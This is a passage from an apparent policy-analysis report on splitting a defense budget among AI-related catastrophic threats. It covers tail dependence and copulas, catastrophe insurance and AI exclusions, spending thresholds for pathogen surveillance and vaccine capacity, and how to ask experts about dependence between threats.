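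The diversion is worthwhile if the chance of the shared failure exceeds about 7 percent. That threshold falls to about 3.4 percent if removing the chance of failure costs only $50 million, and rises to about 14 percent if $100 million only halves it. The threshold is about 20 percent if the failure would disable only the biological and cyber defenses, because the defense against loss of control, which receives the most funding, would still work.

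A government might instead give each of the three funded defenses its own provider. If each provider had a separate 5 percent chance of failing, the total risk would still be 4.5 percent. Providers would fail more often, but each failure would disable only one defense. Separate providers would reduce the chance of several catastrophes happening together, but not the chance of at least one happening.

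A backup provider that takes over when the first one fails works much better. Even if a tenth of the two providers' failures were shared, both would fail only about 0.7 percent of the time, and the total risk would drop to 4.0 percent before counting the cost of the backup. At a 5 percent chance of failure, the government should be willing to take up to about $60 million from the other defenses to pay for a backup.

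## Allowing for extreme losses that arrive together

Two disasters at once can overwhelm responders who could have handled either alone, so a planner needs to know how often the worst losses coincide. An ordinary correlation is a poor measure of this because it combines the rare years of extreme losses with the many mild ones.

### Two pairs with the same correlation

Suppose each of two threats costs a country either nothing or $10 million in a normal year, with equal chances. Once in a hundred years, on average, a disaster adds $50 million to a threat's cost. Normal costs and disasters contribute almost equally to the variance of each threat's cost, so the correlation between the two threats is almost the same whether only their normal costs coincide or only their disasters do.

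| | Normal costs | Disasters | Correlation | Years with two disasters | Reserve that covers 999 years in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | Always match | Independent | 0.50 | 1 in 10,000 | $70 million |
| Second pair | Independent | Always coincide | 0.50 | 1 in 100 | $120 million |

Tail dependence measures the difference between these pairs. It is the chance that one loss is extreme given that the other is extreme, in the limit of ever more extreme losses:

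λ = the limit, as q shrinks to zero, of P(Y is in its worst fraction q, given that X is in its worst fraction q).

If λ is zero, the extremes become unrelated as they get worse. If it is 1, they always arrive together.

Statisticians usually study this with a copula, a function that joins separate loss distributions into a joint one. If F(x) is the chance that the first loss is at most x, and G(y) is the chance that the second is at most y, the copula C gives the chance of both:

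P(X ≤ x and Y ≤ y) = C(F(x), G(y)).

Replacing C with another copula changes how the losses go together without changing the risk from either threat alone.

The Gaussian copula takes its dependence from the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Its tail dependence is zero at any correlation below 1. The Student t copula has a second setting, the degrees of freedom ν, and lower values make joint extremes more common. With correlation ρ, its tail dependence is

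λ = 2 × T(−√((ν + 1)(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ))),

where T is the cumulative distribution function of a Student t variable with ν + 1 degrees of freedom. For ν = 4 and ρ = 0.5, the square root is about 1.29. A t variable with 5 degrees of freedom falls below −1.29 about 12.7 percent of the time, so λ is about 0.25.

The two copulas differ more as the losses become more extreme. The percentages below are the chance that the second loss is as extreme as the first when the correlation is 0.5.

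| First loss is among its worst | Gaussian copula | Student t copula, ν = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 34% |
| 1% | 13% | 29% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 26% |
| Limit | 0% | 25% |

The t copula behaves this way because it amounts to multiplying two normal variables by one shared random factor. Occasionally that factor is very large, and both losses then tend to be extreme. A sudden jump in AI capability could have the same effect on several threats. Even at a correlation of zero, the t copula with 4 degrees of freedom has a tail dependence of about 0.08.

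It is hard to tell from data which copula is right. According to *Testing the Gaussian Copula Hypothesis for Financial Assets Dependences*, a t copula with many degrees of freedom may be statistically indistinguishable from a Gaussian one at moderate correlations. That study was about financial assets, which have long price records.

### Mortgage securities and falling markets

Before 2008, banks combined thousands of mortgages and sold slices of the pool. The junior slices absorbed the first losses. The senior slice lost money only if a large share of borrowers defaulted, so its value depended on how often borrowers defaulted together. *On Default Correlation* (Li, 2000) proposed using copulas to model joint defaults, and the Gaussian version became a standard tool for pricing pools of debt.

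The following figures use a Gaussian copula to model a very large pool of loans. The pool's senior slice loses money if more than 20 percent of the loans default.

| Chance that each loan defaults | Correlation between borrowers | Chance that the senior slice loses money |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.01% |
| 5% | 0.20 | 2.3% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 2.0% |
| 10% | 0.20 | 12% |

Raising the correlation from 0.05 to 0.20 makes a loss about 200 times as likely. Silver (2012) reports in *The Signal and the Noise* that the rating agency Standard & Poor's underestimated real defaults by a similar factor. It put the five-year default risk of its top-rated debt pools at 0.12 percent, and about 28 percent of them defaulted.

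Critics blamed the formula, partly because it has no tail dependence. There were warning signs before the crisis. To match market prices, traders had to use a different correlation for each slice of the same pool of corporate debt.

Defenders of the Gaussian copula reply that the inputs did more damage than the formula. Many forecasts gave too little weight to a nationwide fall in house prices, which would raise every borrower's chance of default at once. The table partly supports them, since even without changing the copula, doubling the default risk does nearly as much harm as quadrupling the correlation. MacKenzie and Spears (2014), who interviewed people who built and used these models, found that many knew the Gaussian copula's weaknesses but kept using it, partly because it gave traders, accountants and managers a common way to talk about prices.

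A t copula would have made joint defaults look more likely, but its results would still have been badly wrong if the individual default risks were badly wrong. A planner dividing a defense budget should therefore get each threat's own risk roughly right under bad conditions before worrying about which copula to use.

Stock markets provide more data. Longin and Solnik (2001), in *Extreme Correlation of International Equity Markets*, found that correlations between countries rise in falling markets but not in rising ones. Ang and Chen (2002), in *Asymmetric Correlations of Equity Portfolios*, found that correlations between US stocks and the overall market in downturns differed by 11.6 percent from what a normal distribution implies. *Copula-based Specification of vector MEMs* (2016) notes that tail dependence is common in financial data. Staudt (2010), in *Tail Risk, Systemic Risk and Copulas*,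 found that the more conservative models often fit best in examples from risk management.

However, some of the apparent rise in correlation is an artifact of higher variance. Suppose one market's movements affect another's, and their correlation is 0.5. If the first market's variance quadruples in a crisis and nothing else changes, the measured correlation rises to about 0.76, because the shared movements are larger relative to the second market's other movements. *No Contagion, Only Interdependence* (Forbes and Rigobon, 2002) corrected for this effect and found almost no increase in correlation during the 1987 stock market crash, the 1994 Mexican crisis or the 1997 Asian crisis.

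The correction matters more to a planner who wants to forecast losses than to someone who has to pay for them. A correlation measured in one crisis may not apply to a crisis of a different size, so the planner needs to know whether the link between two markets became stronger or the shocks became larger. Either way, the person paying faces losses that arrived together.

### When pooling disasters helps

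House fires are nearly independent, so an insurer with thousands of policies can predict its yearly claims fairly well. But hurricanes damage thousands of houses at once. Hurricane Andrew, which struck Florida in August 1992, cost insurers about $15.5 billion, and about a dozen of them failed. Many insurers had based their expectations on recent decades, when few large storms had hit heavily populated parts of the state.

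Insurers have failed after other disasters too. Niakh, Charpentier and colleagues (2025), in *Disaster Risk Financing through Taxation*, report that natural disasters bankrupted 36 US insurers between 1969 and 1998, and that the Florida hurricanes of 2004 and 2005 contributed to another 27 failures. They attribute 20 of the 36 failures to Hurricane Hugo between 1989 and 1993, but Andrew struck in the same period and may have caused some of them.

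Kousky and Cooke (2012), in *Explaining the Failure to Insure Catastrophic Risks*, examine three problems that make such risks expensive to insure. Extreme losses are more common than a normal distribution implies, they tend to arrive together, and tiny correlations between policies add up. If every pair of policies has correlation ρ, two separate groups of N policies each have a correlation of

Nρ/(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

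When the correlation ρ between any two policies is 0.01, the correlation between the total losses of two groups is 0.50 for groups of 100 policies and 0.91 for groups of 1,000. Similarly, attacks on any one hospital and any one water utility might look unrelated even though total losses in the two sectors rise and fall together. A planner should therefore measure dependence between whole sectors, since the correlation between individual organizations may be too small to notice.

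These problems force insurers to hold a great deal of capital. *A Public-Private Insurance Model for Natural Risk Management* (Perazzini, Gnecco and Pammolli, 2020) explains that the cost of that capital can raise premiums so far that buying the insurance is no longer rational.

Pooling can even make extreme losses more frequent. Suppose the chance that a loss exceeds x falls in proportion to x^(−α) when x is large, so that a smaller α means more frequent extremes. For the average of n independent losses to exceed a very high level, usually one of them has to be n times that level. Any given loss is n^α times less likely to be that large, but there are n losses, so the average exceeds the level about n^(1−α) times as often as a single loss does. When α is below 1, that is more often.

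| α | Four losses averaged, compared with one |
|---|---|
| 2 | A quarter as often |
| 1 | Equally often |
| 0.5 | Twice as often |

Real losses cannot grow without limit, so pooling enough of them helps. But a small pool may be worse than none, as Ibragimov, Jaffee and Walden (2009) argue in *Nondiversification Traps in Catastrophe Insurance Markets*. In a simple case, several insurers each hold $40 million and face an independent 10 percent chance of a $100 million loss. Alone, each has a 10 percent chance of failing. If two of them pool, their $80 million cannot cover even one loss, so the pool has a 19 percent chance of failing. If five pool, they can cover two losses, and the chance of failure drops to 0.9 percent.

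No two insurers would want to start such a pool, although all five would gain from it. Ibragimov and colleagues call this a trap and suggest that a central agency could coordinate insurers to get them out of it. In *Diversification Disasters* (2011), they also warn that if every firm diversifies into the same mixture of risks, all the firms may collapse at once. That could be worse for society than a few specialized firms failing at different times.

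Pooling works well when risks are far apart. Three groups of countries already share disaster risk through regional insurance pools. In *Increasing countries' financial resilience through global catastrophe risk pooling*, Ciullo, Strobl and colleagues (2022) simulated 10,000 years of tropical cyclone losses and gave higher scores to pools that better spread the losses that occur about once in 200 years.

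| Pool | Current members | Best members from the region added | Best members from anywhere added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caribbean | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Pacific | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 |

When Ciullo and colleagues designed regional pools from scratch, the best ones left out some close neighbors. The extreme losses of Saint Martin and Sint Maarten, which share an island, had a correlation of 0.95. The number of members mattered less than whether the largest risks lay in different places. In the current Caribbean pool, Jamaica's losses are so large that they limit the benefit of adding other Caribbean members.

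Pooling different hazards can also reduce the capital needed. Perazzini and colleagues modeled joint insurance in Italy against earthquakes and floods, which are uncorrelated, and found that it needed less public capital than two separate schemes. The premiums people were willing to pay still never covered the capital required, so the scheme would not work without a government guarantee. Expected losses were also a poor guide to the reserve, because those from earthquakes were nearly six times those from floods, yet the two hazards needed almost the same amount of public money.

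### How insurers treat AI

In 2025, insurers including AIG, WR Berkley and Great American asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits*, which cites the Financial Times. WR Berkley's proposed wording would exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions.

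Requests for AI exclusions then spread. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for them in 2026, and says state commissioners have approved over 80 percent of requests. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, describes three standard clauses that insurers can add for generative AI. One excludes bodily injury and property damage, another excludes harms such as defamation, and the third excludes both. It may take time to learn how many policies contain these clauses.

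Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's faulty AI agent, but not a failure further up the supply chain that caused a thousand losses at once. In *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures*, Bolivar reports the reinsurance broker's warning that flaws in widely used models could cause losses across industries and countries. The insurer Chubb, in a guide for risk managers, also expects AI losses to become more correlated because incidents unfold quickly, errors repeat across transactions, and companies rely on the same suppliers.

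Not every exclusion is evidence of this fear. According to The Decoder, AIG told Illinois regulators that generative AI is a far-reaching technology and that claims will probably increase. That is a concern about the number of claims, not about whether they arrive together. Insurers also want to remove AI from policies that were not priced to cover it, and lawsuits over copyright and chatbots have been expensive.

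Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, studied whether insurers can cover generative AI. According to Allen, generative AI failed three of nine standard tests of insurability, including the one for the maximum possible loss. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic warned in its filing for a share offering that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed insurers' capacity.

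Other insurers do cover AI risk. CFC added explicit AI cover to seven product lines in June 2026, and Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. Trout, who works for the start-up AIUC, lists AIUC, Armilla, Testudo and Vouch among the young companies competing to price or cover AI risk. The head of the broker Marsh wants insurers to take a more nuanced approach than blanket exclusions (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

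The new cover is small, though. Allen puts the highest limits at $25 million to $50 million per customer. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports an AIUC estimate that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion in direct damage, at least 2,000 times those limits. AIUC sells AI insurance, so it has an interest in a large figure. Chubb covers some AI incidents but excludes events that could affect many customers at once, which are the ones that worry insurers most.

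Cyber insurance has developed in a similar way. Insurers began excluding cyber losses in the late 1990s, and a market for separate cyber policies grew in the 2010s. But since 2023 the insurance market Lloyd's of London has required those policies to exclude state-backed attacks severe enough to disrupt a whole country. So a specialized market can mature and still leave the worst joint losses to governments. Allen proposes a federal backstop for AI, modeled on the program through which the US government shares insurers' losses from terrorism.

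### Reserves, limits and stress tests

A defense budget can include a reserve like an insurer's, which is money or capacity kept free for a bad year. In the example with two pairs of threats, a separate reserve for each threat would have to be $60 million to cover 999 years in 1,000, or $120 million for each pair. A shared reserve of $70 million is enough for a pair if the disasters are independent, but it also has to be $120 million if they always coincide. A government that creates one emergency fund for all four threats should check whether their worst cases have a common cause before it counts on pooling to save money.

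A cash reserve may not be enough, because nobody can hire and train a thousand nurses or network engineers during a crisis. A useful reserve also includes trained people, stored equipment and contracts that let the government call on outside experts.

The next example shows how much it can cost when responders are overloaded. Two threats each have a 10 percent chance of causing a crisis during a budget period. A crisis costs $1 billion if responders can give it their full attention. If both crises happen and there is only one response team, each costs $3 billion, but a second team would keep each at $1 billion. The middle row uses the earlier two-state model, in which fast AI progress makes both threats worse.

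| How the crises are related | Chance of both | Expected damage with one team | Damage that a second team prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1% | $240 million | $40 million |
| Two-state model of AI progress | 2.9% | $317 million | $117 million |
| Always together | 10% | $600 million | $400 million |

In the two-state model, dependence lowered the chance of at least one catastrophe. Here the same dependence raises expected damage by about a third, because losses that a society could survive separately are much worse when they happen together. A planner should therefore pay for extra response capacity mainly where crises are survivable and likely to coincide, since it doesn't help with a loss that society cannot recover from.

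Insurers also limit how much they stand to lose from one event, for example by selling fewer policies on the same coast. A planner could limit the share of defenses that rely on one AI model or cloud provider. The planner can set this limit without estimating how likely the model or provider is to fail, but the limit helps only if the remaining defenses can work without that model or provider.

Stress tests also work without probabilities. In 2009, US regulators tested the 19 largest bank holding companies against the same severe recession and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion in capital. A bank that looked safe on its own had to show that it could survive while the others were in trouble. A defense ministry could test its agencies against a cyberattack on hospitals during an outbreak, while false reports about treatments spread online. Each agency would list the people,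 suppliers and communication channels it would need in the first week, and the ministry would look for any that appeared on more than one list. For example, the hospitals and the power company can't both carry out their plans if they depend on the same 50 incident responders.

Governments are only partly in the same position as insurers. An insurer can refuse a risk or exclude widespread events, but a government will usually have to respond anyway. An attacker, unlike a hurricane, can also wait until responders are busy, so crises that look independent in the records may be deliberately timed to coincide.

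AI catastrophes differ from hurricanes most in the evidence available. Insurers have more than a century of hurricane records and still misjudged Hurricane Andrew, while AI catastrophes have no such records. Even for ordinary AI losses, a 2025 survey of 144 participants in the Lloyd's market, quoted by Allen, found that most answers rested on opinion rather than data. Nobody can use past cases to estimate the tail dependence between an AI-enabled pandemic and a loss of control, so a copula with 4 degrees of freedom would only make a guess look precise.

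A planner can instead calculate how likely the two crises must be to occur together for a second response team to be worth buying. If the team costs $100 million, it pays for itself when the chance of both crises is above 2.5 percent, which requires one crisis to make the other more than 25 percent likely. The planner then has to judge only whether the true figure is above or below 25 percent. The second team is worth buying if plausible estimates run from 30 to 60 percent, but the money should go elsewhere if they run from 5 to 15 percent.

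## Finding the smallest budget at which a defense works

A second response team is worth paying for only if it is large enough to handle a crisis. Many defenses similarly do little or nothing until spending reaches a threshold. The earlier budget splits instead assumed diminishing returns, so the first dollar spent on a threat always did the most good.

Returns on a defense with a threshold follow an S-shaped curve that is flat at first, then steep, then flat again. *Maximizing a Sum of Sigmoids* (Udell and Boyd, 2014) defines a sigmoidal function as one that may curve upward to some point, where each dollar adds more than the last, and then curves downward, where each adds less. One of its examples is bandwidth for videoconferencing, which is nearly worthless until the network can guarantee a certain speed.

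If three defenses each need $300 million to work, splitting $600 million equally gives each one $200 million and none of them works, while fully funding any two gives two working defenses.

### Where thresholds come from

Fixed costs are the simplest reason a defense has a minimum budget. In *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*, Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues estimated that looking for a virus in sewage would, in one case, cost $69,100 a year whether the aim was to notice an outbreak after 1 percent of people had caught the virus or after only 0.01 percent. The cost was the same because the smallest weekly sequencing run a laboratory could buy was enough for either goal.

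Some defenses must reach a certain coverage to contain a threat. If each infected person would otherwise infect three others, an outbreak shrinks only when more than two thirds of people are immune. Vaccinating 40 percent protects those people and slows the spread, but each case still leads to 1.8 new ones. At the top of the S, extra spending adds little. *Data-Driven Infectious Disease Control with Uncertain Resources* (2020) simulated Ebola in Sierra Leone and found that beyond a critical level of resources, more money had only a marginal effect because the epidemic had already slowed.

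A team can also be too small to function. Watching a computer network around the clock takes 168 hours a week, so it takes five analysts working 40-hour weeks. If five water utilities employ four analysts each, every utility goes unwatched for eight hours a week, and an intruder who knows the schedule can wait for the gap. The same 20 people could fully cover four utilities. A shared center with five analysts might cover all five utilities, if one person at a time can handle all the alerts.

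### Pathogen surveillance

Metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, so it can find a virus that nobody was looking for. But very few of the fragments in wastewater come from any one virus, so a laboratory may have to read billions to find it.

Grimm and colleagues combined sequencing data from earlier studies with estimates of how many local people were infected at the time. They worked out how much sequencing it would take to collect 100 fragments of a virus, then used published prices to estimate the yearly cost at one site.

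| Virus and method | Cost to detect before 1% are infected | Cost to detect before 0.01% are infected |
|---|---|---|
| Like norovirus, reading everything | $52,200 to $141,000 | $141,000 to $5.9 million |
| Like the COVID-19 virus, reading everything | $144,000 to $11.8 million | $2 million to over $1 billion |
| Like the COVID-19 virus, enriching for known respiratory viruses | $69,100 to $101,000 | $69,100 to $287,000 |

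Each range comes from applying the same method to data from different studies, and in the widest range the highest figure is about 500 times the lowest. Differences between sewers and between laboratory methods probably explain much of this variation, so no single figure in the table can serve as the threshold for a new site. Enrichment makes detection far cheaper, but it may miss a virus that nobody expected.

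The Nucleic Acid Observatory, a research group which develops such systems, describes a "minimum-viable system" for detecting genetically engineered viruses. It would cost about $1.5 million a year and, in the median simulation, would raise an alert after 0.2 percent of people in the monitored areas had been infected. A version that costs 40 percent less would raise the alert at 0.4 percent. An outbreak that starts outside the monitored areas could grow much larger before triggering an alert. Kaufman and Rice (2024), in *Simulating Approaches to Metagenomic Pandemic Identification*, introduce the simulator behind such estimates and warn that many of its inputs are known only to an order of magnitude.

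By the group's estimate, ten times as much sequencing would lower the alert level from 0.2 to about 0.02 percent, and there is no sharp threshold in these figures for sequencing itself. The threshold comes from how early an alert has to arrive to be useful, which depends on how fast the pathogen spreads. A tenfold increase in sequencing brings the alert forward by about 11 days if infections double every 3.4 days, and by almost three months if they double every 26 days. Extra sequencing therefore gains the most time against a slow pathogen that spreads unnoticed, as HIV once did.

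The number of sites is easier to settle. St-Onge, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Pandemic monitoring with global aircraft-based wastewater surveillance networks*, simulated outbreaks starting in more than 3,200 places and found that 10 to 20 well-chosen airports could provide useful early warning. A network of 20 airports detected outbreaks only about 20 percent more slowly than one that included every international airport, and doubling the smaller network improved detection time by less than 10 percent. But detection took an average of 14 days for an outbreak in Geneva and 67 days for one in Kalemie, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, the shortest and longest averages. The simulation assumed a virus like the one that causes COVID-19, and *Aircraft and Airport Wastewater Surveillance for Public Health Preparedness* notes that evidence from aircraft for other pathogens is limited.

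In *Scaling Pathogen Detection with Metagenomics*, Grimm proposes that the United States spend up to $100 million a year on a national detection system. About $44 million would pay for nasal swabs at 20 airports, which Grimm expects to reveal a new respiratory pathogen before 0.015 percent of air travelers are infected. The figures are based on government cost estimates and on simulations that the proposal doesn't describe. They also come from an advocate of the spending, since Grimm works at the Nucleic Acid Observatory.

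Money for airport surveillance might do more good elsewhere. *Feasibility of wastewater-based detection of emergent pandemics through a global network* points out that surveillance where an outbreak begins works better than testing travelers.

### Standby vaccine capacity

Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023) estimate that $60 billion up front and $5 billion a year would pay for enough factories and supplies to vaccinate 70 percent of the world against a new virus within six months. In their economic model, the program is worth over $500 billion more than waiting for a pandemic before investing. Their earlier version had the same costs but put the gain at over $400 billion, so the size of the benefit is less certain than the conclusion that the program is worthwhile.

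The up-front cost is a hundred times the budget in the $600 million example, but it isn't a true threshold, because the 70 percent and the six months are targets. A smaller program would still vaccinate people sooner than no program. In the COVID-19 vaccine model described earlier, half the budget provided most of the benefit.

Developing a vaccine has a clearer minimum, since half a clinical trial may prove nothing. *Estimating the cost of vaccine development against epidemic infectious diseases* estimates that getting at least one vaccine through an early stage of human trials for each of 11 diseases would cost a minimum of $2.8 billion to $3.7 billion, including the cost of failed candidates. That averages about $250 million to $340 million per disease, though the full range of estimates is several times wider.

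### Independent evaluation of AI models

The computing cost of testing AI models is fairly well documented. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that a public leaderboard spent $40,000 on 21,730 test attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks. A separate reproduction cost $46,000. The cost of a single benchmark run varied by a factor of about 10,000.

Staff probably cost far more than computing, but there is no comparable figure for how many people an independent evaluator needs. A hypothetical team of ten specialists at $300,000 a year each would cost $3 million, or 75 times the leaderboard's computing bill. A funder who paid only for computing could leave the evaluator with nobody to design new tests or investigate odd results. The evaluator may also need access that only the AI company can grant, which a larger budget doesn't guarantee.

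### A threshold in the $600 million example

Suppose biological defense has no effect below $300 million. At $300 million it cuts the biological risk from 4 to 0.5 percent, as on the original curve, and each further $100 million halves the risk. The best split previously gave biological defense $200 million, which now has no effect. Amounts and risks are listed in the order loss of control, biological, cyber, information.

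| Choice | Amounts ($ million) | Remaining risks (%) | Total risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old split | 300 / 200 / 100 / 0 | 1 / 4 / 1 / 1 | 6.9% |
| Drop biological defense and re-divide | 367 / 0 / 167 / 67 | 0.6 / 4 / 0.6 / 0.6 | 5.8% |
| Raise it to $300 million and re-divide the rest | 250 / 300 / 50 / 0 | 1.4 / 0.5 / 1.4 / 1 | 4.3% |

The government should fund biological defense fully, and even abandoning it is better than keeping the old amount. With a total budget of only $300 million, the government should drop biological defense, because that leaves a total risk of 7.6 percent, compared with 11.2 percent if biological defense gets all the money.

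The reason is that the $300 million would reduce more risk elsewhere when the total budget is smaller. Spending it on biological defense removes 3.5 percentage points of risk under either budget. Taking it from the other defenses adds about 1.9 points to their combined risks under the $600 million budget, but about 7.2 points under the $300 million budget, because they would have nothing left.

A slight increase in the budget past about $426 million changes the best split. Biological defense goes from nothing to $300 million, and the allocation for loss of control, the largest threat, falls from about $309 million to $126 million. At $1 billion the threshold no longer matters, because the ordinary best split gives biological defense $300 million anyway.

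A committee that always puts the next million where it removes the most risk would never fund biological defense, because the first million spent there removes none. It has to compare complete ways of dividing the budget instead. Four threats, each either funded or not, give only 16 combinations to check, but 30 separate defenses give more than a billion. Udell and Boyd prove that the general problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. But their algorithm works well when there are few constraints, and a spending limit adds only one constraint.

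### Claims of a threshold

Applicants have a reason to claim that their project won't work below some minimum budget, because they can then argue for the full amount. The economic historian Mark Harrison describes a similar argument in a dispute over Soviet aerospace funding. One side wanted to spread the money over many projects and expected a few to succeed. The other wanted large, centrally controlled projects and argued that these would have "critical mass".

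Berche, Holovatch and colleagues (2015), in *Academic research groups*, tested the idea of critical mass using the British government's 2008 assessment of university research. Average quality rose with group size, but more slowly above about 25 researchers in physics and 13 in applied mathematics. They found no size at which quality suddenly jumped. They define critical mass as half the size at which the gains slow. A new researcher adds more to a group between those two sizes than to a larger one. For groups below critical mass, *The extensive nature of group quality* (2010) finds that moving people in from a large group helps only if enough of them move at once.

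So very small groups are at a disadvantage, but it is gradual. The data are of little use for deciding how large an AI safety team should be, because computer science had three possible turning points, at 11, 33 and 49 researchers. Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen (2020), in *Concentration or dispersal of research funding*, reviewed 92 papers on whether to concentrate research money. They write in Research Professional News that the results are not clear-cut, but that several studies found diminishing returns above a threshold that is usually not very high.

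A planner can ask an applicant what three quarters of the requested budget would achieve. If it would achieve roughly three quarters of the benefit, there is no threshold near the full amount. If the answer is unclear, the planner can compare the harm from believing a false claim of a threshold with the harm from ignoring a true one.

| Total budget | Extra risk from believing a false claim | Extra risk from ignoring a true claim | Believe the claim if it is more likely than |
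|---|---|---|---|
| $600 million | 0.3 points | 2.6 points | 11% |
| $300 million | 0.8 points | 1.1 points | 43% |

With a total budget of $600 million, believing the claim that biological defense fails below a minimum budget means giving it $300 million instead of $200 million. The extra money does some good even if the claim is false, so the claim is worth acting on even if it is doubtful. With a total of $300 million, believing the claim means giving biological defense nothing, which is a serious mistake if an amount below the supposed minimum would have worked.

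Applicants can also understate a threshold to make a project look affordable. If biological defense needed $350 million but got only $300 million of a $600 million budget, the total risk would be 7.6 percent. Giving it $350 million would lower the risk to 4.6 percent, slightly above the 4.3 percent possible if $300 million were enough. The extra $50 million is worth spending if the chance of needing it is above about 11 percent.

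### Pilots, shared funding and stages

A pilot can answer some of these questions cheaply. Suppose the planner thinks the claimed threshold is as likely to be real as not, and a pilot would show which. The pilot would be worth paying up to about $19 million for with a $600 million budget, and up to about $34 million with a $300 million budget. It is worth more with the smaller budget because the planner has more to lose from a wrong guess.

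But a pilot below the threshold has to measure the quantities that determine the threshold. Measuring only risk wouldn't distinguish a defense that needs more money from one that will never work. In wastewater surveillance, a pilot can measure how much of a known virus appears in a site's samples, which would show whether that site is near the low or high end of the cost range that Grimm and colleagues found. *A bilateral US-UK airplane wastewater monitoring pilot* instead tested whether two countries could run such a system together. The six-month pilot at two airports found the arrangement feasible, despite difficulties with coordination.

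The Nucleic Acid Observatory's first sequencing, done with two universities, was enough to detect gastrointestinal viruses very well but not to usefully flag others. Coefficient Giving then gave it $3 million for one year to reach three large sequencing runs a week. By then, sequencing cost an eighth of what the group had estimated two years before. Waiting can lower the smallest budget at which a defense works, but the defense is missing in the meantime.

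Funders who cannot reach a threshold alone may reach it together. Suppose the government with $300 million finds a foundation willing to put $200 million into biological defense. If the government adds $100 million and spends its other $200 million on loss of control, total risk falls to 5.4 percent, compared with 7.6 percent if it drops biological defense. If the foundation withdraws after the government has paid, the risk is 8.7 percent. The government should pay without a guarantee only if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that the foundation will follow through. A pledge that takes effect only when the total reaches $300 million avoids this gamble, but the pledged money can't be used until then.

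Separate programs may not form a working system, even when there are many of them. *Surveillance for Emerging and Reemerging Pathogens Using Pathogen Agnostic Metagenomic Sequencing* found that many US federal agencies used or funded this kind of sequencing, but that no nationwide surveillance system resulted. Doctors might not know where to send a sample. In such a case, paying for coordination may help more than paying for another laboratory.

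Some projects can work without every partner. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, a coordinated global program is the most efficient way to build vaccine capacity, but most countries would gain substantially by investing alone because they would get the first doses. Brazil's net benefit, for example, would be $57 per person, so waiting for a global agreement could be a mistake.

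Paying in stages works for a defense that accumulates, such as a factory. At $100 million a year, a government would reach a $300 million threshold in three years. But a defense made up mainly of salaries might need $300 million every year, which those payments would never reach. Stopping before the threshold can also waste everything already spent. After $200 million, the last $100 million buys the entire drop from 4 to 0.5 percent, so a review at that point should usually favor finishing. But an applicant whose costs keep rising can make the same argument every year. Before the first payment, the funder should write down what evidence it will require for the next one and how much it will spend in total before giving up.

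## Asking experts how threats and failures depend on one another

The case for a second response team depended on how likely a second crisis becomes once the first has happened. There are no past AI catastrophes to estimate this from, so a planner has to ask experts, who find such questions hard. Clemen and Reilly (1999) proposed building models from correlations that experts estimate, but acknowledged that judging them reliably may look like "a tall order".

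### Which question to ask

*Assessing dependence* (Clemen, Fischer and Winkler, 2000) reports two experiments on six ways of asking how closely two quantities are related. Asking directly for the correlation produced more accurate and less scattered answers than the other methods, and participants found it easier. *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017), a review of the field, adds that questions about conditional probability (the chance of one thing given another) came fourth in accuracy and were among the most likely to produce contradictory answers. Questions about the chance of both things happening together were the least accurate.

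These results may not carry over to AI catastrophes, because the participants were business students judging familiar pairs such as height and weight, or a stock and its index. Morales-Nápoles, Hanea and Worm (2014), in *Experimental results about the assessments of conditional rank correlations by experts*, asked 14 graduate students and researchers how power-plant emissions relate to fine particles in the air in Alabama. For the real relationships, the average error was 0.23 with questions about correlations and 0.43 with questions about conditional probabilities. For relationships altered to make less physical sense, the errors were 0.46 and 0.49. People seem to judge correlations well when they know how things normally behave, and nobody has that knowledge of AI catastrophes.

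Correlation is also a confusing measure for rare events that either happen or don't. If one event has a 10 percent chance and another has a 2 percent chance, their correlation cannot exceed 0.43, so an expert who thinks the link is fairly strong and answers 0.6 has given an impossible value.

A conditional question is therefore probably the better choice here, as long as someone checks the answers. Conditional probabilities were also a favored form in the 53 case studies that Werner and colleagues reviewed in 2017, often because they fit directly into the model. A verbal scale from "very strong negative" to "very strong positive" also did well in the experiments. It could be used alongside the conditional question, since Clemen and colleagues found that averaging one person's answers to several kinds of question can improve accuracy.

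### A procedure

1. Define each event so precisely that two strangers would agree on whether it had happened.
2. Ask each expert for the probability of each event separately.
3. Ask the conditional question: if a major AI-enabled cyberattack happened by 2030, how likely is an AI-enabled biological attack by then? Ask the same question for a world without the cyberattack.
4. Check that the answers are coherent, meaning that they could all be true together, and return any contradiction to the expert.
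5. Ask for the reasons, including any common cause that would make both events more likely.
6. Combine the experts' answers.

Defining the threats is harder than it seems. "Biological attack" could mean the release of a pathogen or the much rarer case in which a release causes mass injury. A usable definition might require at least 10,000 deaths before the end of 2030 and a finding by a named body that AI gave essential help.

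Suppose an expert gives each attack a 10 percent chance and answers 30 percent to the conditional question. It helps to picture 1,000 possible futures.

| | Biological attack | No biological attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| No cyberattack | 70 | 830 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

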